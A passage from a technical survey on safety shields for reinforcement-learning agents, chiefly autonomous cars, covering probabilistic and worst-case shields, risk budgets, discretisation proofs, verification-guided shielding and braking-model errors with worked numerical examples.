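For a car, direct evidence supports using a shield and switching it on before training starts. The evidence on whether to mask or replace actions comes mainly from the drone results, where the better choice depended on the learning algorithm. The advice on what to record after a correction also comes from the drone results. None of these experiments shows how the two placements compare in traffic with several other road users. A fair test would train the same learner on the same road, once with a preemptive shield and once with a post-posed shield, compute both shields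 from the same game, and try more than one way of recording the corrected actions.

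## Shields that allow a bounded probability of harm

In the safety game, an unlikely danger counts as much as a likely one, so the shield can bring a car almost to a standstill in town. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and, in the model, could be in the car's path one step later. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² may then drive at no more than 14 km/h when it is 2 metres from her and 7 km/h at half a metre, and it can never drive past. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that such a shield may block most actions. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, write that high uncertainty can leave a car with no action that satisfies a hard constraint, so it often has to accept some risk to make progress.

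A probabilistic shield replaces the worst-case opponent with a model that assigns a probability to each behaviour of the surroundings, and it allows actions whose risk stays below a chosen limit. In the car-following game, suppose the tractor stands still with probability 0.01 in each step and otherwise moves 1 cell. Accelerating at a gap of 6 cells and speed 2 then leads to a collision only if the tractor stands still for three steps in a row, so the risk is one in a million. The worst-case shield still forbids this action.

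### Computing the risk of each action

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues compute Prᵐᵃˣ(s, a ⊨ φ) for every state s and action a. This is the highest probability of satisfying the LTL formula φ if the car takes action a in state s and the best possible actions from then on. They reduce this to the problem of reaching a set B of states. For a left turn, B contains the states in which the car has completed the turn. A collision ends the drive, so the car can no longer reach B.

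The calculation, called value iteration, starts with P(s, a) = 1 for states in B and 0 for all others. For the states outside B it then repeats the update

P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

until the numbers settle. The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The safety game has the same structure, except that its environment always picks the worst next state, while here each next state counts in proportion to its probability.

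The designer sets a threshold λ, and the shield offers the agent the acceptable actions

Act(s) = {a : Prᵐᵃˣ(s, a ⊨ φ) > λ}

An unlucky outcome can leave the car in a state where no action meets the threshold. The shield then falls back on the action with the highest probability of satisfying φ.

For the tractor, φ is G ¬collision. With λ = 0.9999, the two kinds of shield decide as follows when the agent wants to accelerate from speed 2 to speed 3:

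| Gap in cells | Best probability of never colliding | Worst-case shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9703 | blocks | blocks |
| 5 | 0.9997 | blocks | blocks |
| 6 | 0.999999 | blocks | allows |
| 7 | 1 | allows | allows |

### A left turn past a car and a pedestrian

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues tested the method on a simulated left turn at a junction without traffic lights. The ego vehicle follows a fixed path and chooses between accelerations of −4, −2, 0 and 2 m/s². A pedestrian walks over one of three crossings at a randomly varying speed of about 1 m/s. One other car obeys simple right-of-way rules, with up to 1 m/s² randomly added to or subtracted from its acceleration. If the pedestrian or the other car is absent, a new one appears in the next step with probability 0.7. The specification is ¬collision U goal, meaning "no collision until the turn is complete",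 with λ = 0.9999.

They compared a shielded deep Q-network with a hand-written rule-based driver, an agent that picked acceptable actions at random, and an unshielded deep Q-network penalized for collisions. The table gives collision rates and average steps to the goal over 10,000 simulated drives.

| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random acceptable action | 0.00%, 77.1 steps | 0.00%, 76.3 steps | 0.00%, 87.3 steps |
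| Rule-based driver | 0.05%, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
| Unshielded learner | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
| Shielded learner | 0.00%, 17.2 steps | 0.00%, 22.4 steps | 0.00%, 28.5 steps |

The random baseline agent never collided even though it had learned nothing, so the safety comes from the shield. It also took three to five times as long as the shielded learner. The formula requires the car to reach its goal, but the shield does not force it to move, because waiting one more step usually leaves the turn just as achievable. Only the reward gives the agent a reason to hurry. The unshielded learner needed a carefully chosen penalty. At −5, the largest penalty tested, the car stayed where it started.

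Ten thousand drives without a collision are weak evidence that the shield meets a threshold this strict. At 95 per cent confidence, they rule out only collision rates above about 0.03 per cent, which is three times what λ = 0.9999 seems to permit. The simulated road users also behaved according to the probabilities used to compute the shield, so the result doesn't show how well it would work with real road users.

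Discretisation is another source of error. The grid spacing is 2 metres for positions, 2 m/s for vehicle speeds and 1 m/s for the pedestrian's speed. Between grid points, the shield estimates the probability as a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points. If this estimate can be too high by up to ε, it must exceed λ + ε to guarantee that the true probability exceeds λ. With λ = 0.9999, that is possible only if ε is below 0.0001, because no probability can exceed 1. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues recommend a more conservative threshold to allow for this error, but they do not report a value for ε.

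### Several cars and pedestrians

The grid has 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, which makes about 23 million combinations. Adding another car would raise the number to nearly 19 billion. For the scenario with both a car and a pedestrian, the left-turn study therefore solved a separate model for each and allowed only actions that were acceptable in both. If there were none, the ego vehicle braked hard.

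Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, solved the 23 million combinations together, so their model includes interactions such as a car yielding to a pedestrian. They then split a busy junction into small scenes, each with the ego vehicle, one other car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. Three cars, two pedestrians and one obstacle make six scenes. The shield looks up each action's probability of success in every scene and uses the lowest. It always includes one absent car and one absent pedestrian, to allow for road users who have not yet appeared.

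Computing time grows with the number of scenes. At ten decisions per second, the program could not run in real time with more than seven cars and one pedestrian. However, Bouton and colleagues consider two decisions per second reasonable and note that the look-ups could run in parallel.

The evaluation used 10,000 simulations over five scenarios: noisy sensors, a hidden car, a car that yields to a pedestrian, a car that yields to the ego vehicle, and a steady flow of both cars and pedestrians. No shielded policy collided, including the shielded rule-based driver. In the busiest scenario, the unshielded learner was about twice as fast as the rule-based driver but had collisions. The shielded learner was nearly as fast as the unshielded one.

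Bouton and colleagues warn that taking the lowest probability across scenes may be too cautious in a crowd. It can also be too optimistic, because the probability computed for a single scene is not a guarantee for the whole junction. If the chance of avoiding each of seven cars is 0.9999 and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all seven is about 0.9993, but the lowest single value is still 0.9999. Each scene's probability also depends on the agent taking the best later actions for that scene alone. Braking might be the safest response to a pedestrian ahead, while a car from the side might call for accelerating. An action can then score well in both scenes even though no later actions would avoid both collisions.

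### How small risks add up over a trip

Prᵐᵃˣ(s, a ⊨ φ) is the probability of satisfying φ if the car drives as safely as possible after action a. A learning agent does not drive this way, because its next action may again only just pass the threshold.

Let V(s) be the highest achievable probability of success from state s. The shield accepts an action if the expected value of V at the next state is at least λ · V(s). The fallback action keeps that expected value at V(s). After n decisions from the initial state s₀, the shield therefore guarantees a success probability of only λⁿ · V(s₀). With λ = 0.999, the guarantee after 1,000 decisions is about 37 per cent of V(s₀).

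With λ = 0.9999, the shield guarantees a success rate of 99.72 per cent over the 28 steps of the average shielded turn past a car and a pedestrian, so up to 28 turns in 10,000 could fail. Over an hour of driving at two decisions per second, it guarantees only 49 per cent. The actual risk can be far lower, although the threshold does not ensure this. If the random agent had taken the full risk allowed at each of its 87 steps, about 87 of its 10,000 drives would have ended in a collision, but none did.

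Other designs change the threshold without solving this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares every action with the safest one available, because in some states all actions are risky and a fixed threshold would allow none of them. In the version in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), the shield allows an action with risk r if δ · r is no greater than the lowest available risk. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action has a risk of 0.3, the shield allows risks up to 0.6. If the safest action has no risk, the shield allows only actions without risk, just like a worst-case shield, so it would block the acceleration at 6 cells.

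They also compute risks over a limited number of future steps, because the probability of a violation in the long run is often one, and errors in the model can accumulate. In the computer game Snake, their shield computed risks over 15 steps. The shielded agent never lost a game through a collision and won about 96 per cent of games, compared with 54 per cent for an unshielded agent. But a limited look-ahead restarts at each decision, so it doesn't bound the risk over a long drive either.

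### A risk budget that lasts the whole trip

To limit the total risk, a shield must account for the risks the car has already taken. Suppose the probability of a collision during a trip must not exceed 0.1, and the agent has two opportunities for a manoeuvre with a collision risk of 0.06. Either one is acceptable alone, but together they bring the risk to about 0.116. The second is therefore acceptable only if the agent did not take the first, and a shield cannot determine this from the current state alone.

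Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with a complete record of the trip, can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the agent reaches one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states is therefore safe. But when the agent proposes the fatal action, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the other state. If the shield allows the fatal action in both states, a policy that always takes it has a total risk of 1. The shield therefore has to block the fatal action in at least one state, which interferes with the safe policy that takes it only there.

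Heck and colleagues also tested shields that make a fixed assumption about the other branches. Pessimistic shields, which assume the worst, allowed the same actions as worst-case shields. Optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and did not reliably keep the probability of harm within the limit. A third kind, which the program extends step by step while the agent acts, kept the guarantee and allowed significantly more actions. However, it can require a very large set of recorded histories.

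Another solution is to make the agent decide in advance where it will take risks. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the permitted risk to the state and so bounds the total risk, provided that the safety-relevant probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method and calls the added quantity a violation budget. With every action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the probability-weighted average must not exceed the current budget. In the two-state example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to one state and 0 to the other. Every safe policy remains possible under this method.

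Suppose a trip behind the tractor has a risk budget of 10 in a million, and the agent accelerates at a gap of 6 cells and speed 2. The tractor stands still with probability 0.01, in which case the lowest achievable risk becomes 100 in a million. Accelerating therefore uses 1 in a million of the budget, and about 9 in a million remain if the tractor moves on. The agent can repeat the manoeuvre each time the car returns to the same gap and speed, using the same amount of the budget. As long as the tractor keeps moving on, the shield allows the manoeuvre ten times and blocks the eleventh attempt. A threshold of 0.9999 per decision would allow it indefinitely.

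### When the probabilities are uncertain

These calculations treat the tractor's 0.01 as exact, but such a probability has to be estimated from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each probability with a confidence interval calculated from samples, then assume the most harmful values inside the intervals. If the tractor stood still in 10 of 1,000 observed steps, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.0048 to 0.0183. At the upper end, accelerating at 6 cells has a risk of about 6 in a million instead of 1 in a million, so the budget of 10 in a million allows it only once.

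They define what such a shield should achieve in three terms:

- *Realizability*: an agent that has complied with the shield up to now can always continue to comply, whatever the adversary picks.
- *Soundness*: every policy that complies with the shield violates the specification with probability p at most, whatever the adversary picks.
- *Approximate optimality*: for every safe policy there is a compliant one whose return, with discount factor γ, is lower by ε at most.

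Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is realizable and sound. If all intervals contain the true values, the shield is also sound for the real system, so the guarantee has the same confidence level as the intervals. Approximate optimality needs more assumptions. One is that every sequence of the abstraction's states and the agent's actions corresponds to at most one sequence of full states. A driving model that rounds distances to cells would normally break this assumption. The shield would still be sound, but it might exclude the best safe policy.

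Samples also cannot prove that an event is impossible. Tractors may be able to reverse even if none did in a million observed steps. The method therefore needs either a list of all possible transitions or a known positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

The tests used a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, with three training runs each. Shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few samples, while the robust shields met it. But with too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. Each safety figure came from evaluations of only 15 episodes, so the proof supports the guarantee better than the measurements do.

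Samples can also come from the agent's own training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that starts out cautious and becomes more permissive as the estimates improve. If an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it and so collects data about it. The adaptive shield stores no history, and its designers acknowledge that it ignores risks the agent has already taken.

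### Rules about risk, and models that mix chance with opponents

A single limit on the probability of a crash cannot express every requirement. An operator may also want the car to avoid situations in which a human would have to take over. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a 2026 conference paper, compute shields for a logic in which one statement about probability can contain another. Their experiments use the formula

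P≥0.9(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe))

The inner part holds in states from which the agent's probability of staying safe forever is at least 0.6. The whole formula requires the agent to remain in such states forever with probability at least 0.9. The shield adds a value for each part of the formula to the agent's state, much as the budget does for a single limit. The proofs cover safety at all times, including during training, and optimality among safe policies, but they assume that the probabilities are known. The tests again used media streaming, a bomb grid and two sizes of Pacman, the larger with more than 100,000 states.

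TempestPy, the Python library presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, lets people without expertise in formal methods use probabilistic shields. The user supplies a model, a safety property, a risk threshold and a function that maps the agent's observations to model states. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action once, before training, and supplies either a mask or a replacement action. If every action exceeds the threshold, the mask leaves only the least risky ones.

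The model can be an MDP or a *stochastic game*, in which some events happen by chance and opponents choose others. A driving model could treat a skid on a wet road as chance and the driver ahead as an opponent. In one test, an agent crossing slippery tiles beside lava had a few accidents with a risk threshold of 0.01 or 0.001. In another, an agent with a threshold of zero persistently avoided an opponent. TempestPy applies the threshold to each decision separately, so the risk can accumulate over time if the threshold is above zero. The current version also has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

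The published tests of robust shielding, *SC2* and TempestPy include no driving tasks. The driving results come from the two junction studies, whose thresholds apply to individual decisions.

### A worst case or a probability

The worst-case guarantee holds for a trip of any length, as long as every road user stays within the assumed limits. However, the designer has to assume that some behaviour, such as a tractor reversing, never happens. A probabilistic model can give such behaviour a tiny probability and still produce a useful shield for a trip of limited length.

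That shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its probabilities, and small errors in them can greatly change the risk. For example, the risk of accelerating at 6 cells is the cube of the probability that the tractor stands still, so if that probability is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the risk is 1,000 times higher.

An error in the structure of the model can make the calculated risk just as wrong. Suppose the tractor stands still in 1 per cent of steps, as assumed, but always for ten steps at a time. When it is moving, a stop begins with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and after that the accelerating car can no longer avoid a collision. The true risk is again about 1,000 times the calculated one. More data would not reveal the mistake if the model still treated the steps as independent, because the estimate of 1 per cent is correct. The error does not affect the worst-case shield, which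 allows for any sequence of stops.

For driving, this favours worst-case assumptions wherever the car can still make reasonable progress under them. Behind a tractor, for example, they require one extra cell. No worst-case shield will let the car pass the pedestrian at the kerb, so the designer has to estimate how often pedestrians step out. The designer should also limit the total risk over the whole trip, since the car may pass hundreds of pedestrians.

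## From grid cells to continuous vehicle motion

Worst-case and probabilistic shields both work on a finite model, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. A shield that measures the gap to the car ahead in 2-metre cells treats gaps of 10.1 and 11.9 metres alike. Its proof covers the real car only if the model allows for everything that could happen from either gap.

### When a strategy that is safe on the grid is safe for the car

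Brorholt and colleagues, who built the cruise-control shield described earlier, state the condition as a theorem. They cut the continuous state space into boxes of equal size, the cells, and write [s] for the cell that contains the state s. The agent chooses an action at the start of each period, say every half second, and the car then moves continuously until the next choice. The model contains a transition

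μ →ᵃ μ′

from cell μ to cell μ′ whenever action a can take the car from at least one state in μ to at least one state in μ′ within one period. In the game, the agent picks an action and the environment picks any cell to which that action has a transition. A cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe.

The transfer theorem states that if a strategy ν keeps this game in safe cells, then the strategy σ(s) = ν([s]) keeps the continuous system in safe states. The strategy σ looks up the car's cell and allows whatever ν allows there.

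The proof is short. Take any run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … in which σ allowed every action. Action aᵢ took the car from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, so the model contains a transition from [sᵢ] to [sᵢ₊₁] under aᵢ. Since σ allowed aᵢ in sᵢ, ν allows it in [sᵢ]. The cells [s₀], [s₁], … therefore form a play of the game under ν, and ν keeps every such play in safe cells. Each sᵢ lies in a cell that contains only safe states, so it is safe too. (As in any safety game, the run has to start in the winning region.)

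The proof relies on the faithfulness condition of Alshiekh and colleagues, with cells as labels. For a grid, the condition requires that the equations of motion be correct and that the transitions cover every point of a cell, including those next to its edges.

The theorem also does not rule out collisions between decisions, because Brorholt and colleagues call a run safe if the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … at decision times are safe. A car 4.5 metres long at 54 km/h covers 7.5 metres in half a second. At one decision its front bumper can be 1 metre short of a pedestrian, and at the next its rear bumper can be 2 metres past her. Both states are collision-free, even though the car ran her over between them.

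A designer can close this gap by computing every state the car passes through during the period, or by adding a margin. Every moment is within a quarter of a second of a decision, and the car moves at most 3.75 metres in that time. If the rule requires more than 3.75 metres between car and pedestrian at every decision, the car cannot touch a stationary pedestrian between decisions. The required margin grows with the car's speed and the length of the period.

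### How rounding breaks the proof, and what it costs to repair it

Suppose the cells are 2 metres long, the period is half a second and a car travels at 1 m/s, so it moves 0.5 metres per period. A simple program might represent each cell by its midpoint, compute the next position and round it to the nearest cell. From the midpoint of the first cell, at 1 metre, the car reaches 1.5 metres, which is still in the first cell, so the car never moves in this model. The real car leaves the cell after four periods at most, and it could reach a wall that is out of range in the model.

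A sound model has to account for every position in the cell. In half a second at 1 m/s, a car that starts between 0 and 2 metres ends up between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, so the model must allow it both to stay in its cell and to move to the next. But the environment can then choose the same option at every step, so the model also includes a car that never moves and one that advances 2 metres every half second, which is 4 m/s.

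To be sound, the shield has to guard against all of this imaginary motion, which makes it less permissive. If the creeping car needs one more period to stop, it is safe 0.5 metres from a stop line, but on this grid the shield must keep it more than 2 metres away.

The spurious speed can be as high as the cell length divided by the decision period. Deciding more often therefore makes the problem worse unless the cells also shrink. With 2-metre cells and ten decisions per second, a sound model lets the creeping car advance at 20 m/s.

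Rounding speeds can be even worse, because braking may then have no effect in the model. Suppose one cell contains all speeds from 2 to 4 m/s, and braking reduces speed by 1 m/s per period. The new speed lies between 1 and 3 m/s, so the environment may keep the car in the same cell every period. The car then never slows down in the model, and the winning region contains no state in which it approaches an obstacle at this speed. Speed cells 1 m/s wide avoid this, because each braking action moves the car down exactly one cell.

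Finer cells reduce these errors, but halving the cells' side length in k dimensions multiplies their number by 2ᵏ. When Brorholt and colleagues halved the side length for the cruise-control model, which has one distance and two speeds, the number of cells rose from 190,000 to 1.5 million. A car that can also steer needs at least four dimensions even on an empty road (two position coordinates, a heading, and a speed). In four dimensions, halving the side length twice multiplies the number of cells by 256.

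### Computing the transitions

For each cell and action, the program has to find every cell the system could reach within one period. Brorholt and colleagues note that no algorithm can do this exactly for motion in general, because the problem becomes undecidable when the equations contain functions such as sines and cosines. The equations of a turning car contain such functions, so the program has to approximate, and it may include cells the system cannot reach or miss cells it can.

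*Reachability analysis* starts from the whole cell and follows the set of possible states through many small time steps, enclosing the set at each step in a shape certain to contain it. The result is an over-approximation that includes every possible transition and may include some impossible ones, so the transfer theorem applies. *Sampling* places n evenly spaced points per dimension in the cell, simulates one period from each and records the cells where the simulations end. It can miss transitions, so the theorem doesn't apply.

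Brorholt and colleagues compared the two on a bouncing ball, a system with two dimensions, height and velocity. A player decides ten times per second whether to hit the ball, and a hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The ball loses between 3 and 15 per cent of its speed at each bounce, and the player must keep it from coming to rest. The table also includes their results for cruise control and an industrial oil pump. To test the sampled shields, the researchers had an agent that chose actions at random play a million episodes behind each one.

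| System | Cells | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 900,000 | sampling, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Ball | 900,000 | sampling, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| Ball | 3.6 million | sampling, n = 4 | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| Ball | 3.6 million | reachability, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | start state judged unsafe |
| Ball | 3.6 million | reachability, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |
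| Cruise control | 190,000 | sampling, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | start state judged unsafe |
| Cruise control | 1.5 million | sampling, different values of n | 13 to 36 min | no unsafe run found |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | sampling, n = 4 | 5 h 23 min | no unsafe run found |

On the same grid, sampling was about 130 times faster than the reachability analysis that succeeded. That analysis took 41 hours because it checked 7.2 million pairs of cell and action, at about a fiftieth of a second each. That is acceptable for a computation that engineers run once, but the ball is an easy case. Its equations are linear between bounces, and Brorholt and colleagues point out that reachability analysis is relatively efficient for such systems.

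The over-approximation also needed a short time step and a fine grid to be useful. Doubling the time step enlarged the enclosing shapes so much that the program classified the start state as unsafe. With 900,000 cells, the program could not prove that any safe strategy existed, although sampling on the same grid produced shields that passed the test.

The unsafe run shows how sampling can miss a transition. In the same 2-metre cell, a car travels at 0.9 m/s, and the sample points are at 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The car moves 0.45 metres per period, so the simulations end at 0.95 and 1.95 metres, both inside the cell. The sampled model therefore treats the car as stationary, as the rounded model did. With four sample points, the simulation from 1.75 metres ends at 2.2 metres, in the next cell, so the model includes the missing transition.

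The statistical result for cruise control is a 99.9995 to 100 per cent probability that a run is safe, at 99 per cent confidence. A million runs without a violation roughly support this figure. The published lower limit for the ball is 99.9999 per cent, which would take roughly five million violation-free runs to support. Even with the cruise-control result, a fleet making a million drives a day could have five violations a day without contradicting the evidence.

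The figure also comes from a random agent in the simulator. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely and so would test the shield less. But a trained agent rewarded for following closely can test it more, because it will spend most of its time at the edge of what the shield allows, where a missing transition causes failures.

Another of their systems, a voltage converter, shows how much test results and proof can differ. On its coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed the test with no failed runs. With three or four points, the program found more transitions and classified the start state as unsafe, so the first shield existed only because the sampling had missed some transitions. The grid was probably too conservative. The worst-case play in the game combines transitions that start from different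 points in each cell, and no real run may be able to follow them all.

For driving in a straight line, a program can account for every cell reachable from a given cell by simulating only that cell's corners. The next gap increases with the current gap and the speed of the car ahead, and it decreases with the speed of the ego vehicle. The next speeds increase with the current ones. The extreme outcomes therefore come from the corners, so the program simulates these under the strongest and weakest acceleration of the car ahead and includes every cell between the extremes. Steering breaks this pattern, because turning further left can move the car forwards or backwards along the road, depending on its heading.

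Later work has reduced the memory and computation that grids need. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that automates the whole method and compresses the finished shield into a decision tree. The program still approximates the transitions by simulation, so its guarantee has the same gap. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) transformed the state before passing it to the shield. For a car approaching a wall, for example, the boundary of the safe states is a curve in a grid of distance and speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If the grid instead uses the distance that would remain after a full stop, the boundary is a straight line, which large cells can follow closely.

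### Shields that reason about numbers directly

A rule often compares a few quantities with one another or with fixed limits. A shield for such a rule only needs to distinguish situations where these comparisons give different results, and there may be far fewer of these than cells in a grid. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) describes an early example, a shield that first corrects true-or-false signals and then predicts suitable real values by linear regression. Its tests included a simulated automotive powertrain.

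Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, use a logic in which comparisons between numbers take the place of atomic propositions. In their main example, the surroundings set a whole number x and the agent answers with a whole number y:

G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

Their program replaces the three comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x with true-or-false variables. It adds a formula that specifies which combinations of truth values the agent can produce for each class of inputs, then solves the resulting game in ordinary LTL. At run time, the shield finds the class of the actual x, chooses a combination that the solved game allows, and computes a y that produces it. Suppose x is 5 in one step and 10 in the next. In the second step, y must be greater than 9 and at most 10. If the agent proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10, the only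 legal value.

Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the agent and shield together satisfy the safety formula, whatever the agent proposes. The proof requires a theory of numbers in which a program can decide certain statements of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …". It involves no rounding, but a more precise shield still takes longer to compute. The program can save time by ignoring inputs that leave the agent more options than other inputs do, but the shield then blocks some legal answers.

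The rule above does not describe motion. A car's next position depends on its current position and speed, so the formula must refer to values from the previous step. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) point out that this makes the existence of a shield undecidable in general, so a program that checks for one might never finish. They make the problem decidable again by restricting it to known, deterministic dynamics, where the current values and the action fully determine the next values that matter to the rule.

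They call a shield *proper* if it has a safe action for every possible observation, and they check this property before deployment. Their main test was a simulated robot that had to find its way past obstacles without a map. It received 30 continuous values, 23 of them distances measured by lidar, and issued two continuous commands, a turn and a step forwards or backwards. One trained policy, deprived of its lidar readings, collided in 78 per cent of its runs without a shield and in none with a shield against collisions.

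The check also found a fault that testing had missed. To stop the robot from going in circles, the researchers added a rule against repeating an action in the same place. With one setting of this rule, the robot always had a permitted action in 500 test episodes, but the check proved that there are situations where it has none.

A car is harder to shield than this robot because it has momentum. The robot's commands set the distance it moves in the next step, so it can always stand still, and its collision rules need to look only one step ahead. A car at 50 km/h that looked only one step ahead would detect an obstacle too late to stop. Its rules would have to account for stopping distance, which means the designer would need to work out that condition by hand or extend the formula over many steps. Kim and colleagues also list computing time as an open problem, since their shield solves a mathematical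 problem whenever it needs a replacement command.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this overhead in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by switching the shield off wherever they can prove that the neural network is safe without it. A sampling program first splits the inputs into regions that look safe and regions that contain a known failure. A verification program then tries to prove that the seemingly safe regions are safe. At run time, the shield is active only in regions that were not proven safe.

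Five networks were tested in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task with obstacles. None had collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs that would make each of them collide. Keeping the shield active all the time made an episode take 31 to 40 times as long to compute. The new method reduced this to 13 to 22 times as long, with the shield active 29 to 45 per cent of the time. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network.

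To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification on a robot task like the one Kim and colleagues used. The guarantee there is only probabilistic because it rests on the sampling program. Unlike an ordinary shield, their shield also needs a new verification whenever engineers retrain the network, so the method suits a finished driving policy better than one that is still learning.

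### A grid learned from data

All the methods so far require a simulator or equations of motion. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a shield from recorded transitions. They look for a set of states such that, from each state in the set, some sequence of choices keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For N = 1, the shield allows an action only if the data show with sufficient confidence that the next state will be in the set.

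The method assumes a *linear MDP*, in which the probability of reaching any set A of states has the form

P(A | x, u) = φ₁(x, u)ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u)ν_d(A)

Here x is the state and u the action. The d features φ are known functions, and the effects of the unknown ν are estimated from the data. For a continuous state space, the program evaluates these probabilities on a lattice of points. To cover the states between the points, it subtracts d · L · δ from each estimate, where δ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest lattice point and L limits how fast a feature can change. A finer lattice makes this term smaller.

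Hashimoto and colleagues estimate which states can remain in a given set. They prove that, if the set is fixed in advance, every state in their estimate can remain in it, with a chosen level of confidence. The proof would not hold if they used the same data to find a good set and to certify it, so they certify each candidate with fresh, independent data. They leave open how to establish the overall confidence when the shield is updated many times during learning.

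The experiment used a modified version of MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The state consists of position and velocity, the lattice has 200 by 30 points, and the agent has three actions. Without a shield, a DQN agent stayed within the limits throughout training in 9 of 30 runs. With the shield, it did so in all 30 and reached the goal in 28 runs instead of 23. For a second learning algorithm, SARSA, the shield improved safety by the same amount but reduced the number of runs that reached the goal from 23 to 20.

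The simulated car cannot exactly satisfy the proof's main assumption, that the system is a linear MDP, so these results do not test the proof. In a linear MDP with smooth features, two almost identical states must have almost identical probabilities for every set of next states. The simulated car moves deterministically, so two slightly different states lead with certainty to different next states. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the linear MDP as a compromise and do not claim that physical systems are linear. For a real car, engineers would have to measure the error this compromise introduces and allow for it.

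### Friction, brake lag and errors in the model

No set of equations describes a car exactly. Engineers can still obtain a proof if they write the next state as a prediction plus an error,

s′ = f(s, a) + w, with w in a bounded set W

and let the environment choose w in every step. The successors of a cell are then all the cells that f(s, a) + w can reach from any state s in the cell, for any error w in W. The transfer theorem holds for every car whose errors stay within W. Brorholt and colleagues treat random effects in a similar way, either sampling them as an extra dimension or using the worst value if they know it. For the ball, this is the bounce that costs the most speed.

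On a grid, a tiny position error can make the model much less precise. With cells of 0.5 metres, a car at exactly 1 m/s moves one cell every half second, so the model needs only one transition. If the car's position after each step is uncertain by 1 centimetre either way, a car near the edge of a cell may end up one cell too far or one cell short. The model must then allow movements of 0, 1 and 2 cells, which correspond to speeds from 0 to 2 m/s.

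Tyre friction limits how hard a car can brake. A deceleration of 8 m/s² is realistic on dry asphalt, but on ice it may be no more than 1 m/s². From 72 km/h, the car needs 25 metres to stop on asphalt and 200 on ice. A single braking bound that covers both would make the car keep the longer distance even on dry asphalt. The designer can reduce this unnecessary distance by computing a separate shield for each road condition, provided that the car can reliably detect the condition.

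**Actuator lag** is the time between a command and its full effect. Suppose the brakes start to act 0.3 seconds after the command and then slow the car by 4 m/s². From 72 km/h, the car stops after 56 metres, 6 metres more than without the lag. If the model treats the lag as a disturbance that can occur in any half-second step, then in the worst case it occurs in every step. The brakes then work for only 0.2 seconds of each step, and the car needs 128 metres to stop. This happens because the model's state doesn't record that the brakes were already on. Adding one bit for whether the last command was to brake brings the distance back to 56 metres but doubles the number of cells.

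W can also include other errors, such as those caused by the car's load, a slope or the wind. Engineers can estimate the size of these errors by comparing predictions with test drives. These comparisons can show that a bound is too small, but they cannot prove that it is large enough.

If the real error exceeds the bound, the theorem no longer applies, but an accident does not always follow. The spare distance added by rounding may absorb the error and keep the car in the winning region, where a shield that looks up the current cell again can continue to work. If the car is outside that region, it depends on its fallback, such as braking.

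Small errors in the braking bound can have severe consequences. A shield that assumes a deceleration a may let a car at speed v come within v²/(2a) of a stationary obstacle before it forces the car to brake. If the brakes achieve only a′, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of

v · √(1 − a′/a)

A car initially travelling at 72 km/h hits the obstacle at 23 km/h if its brakes are 10 per cent weaker than assumed, and at 36 km/h if they are 25 per cent weaker.

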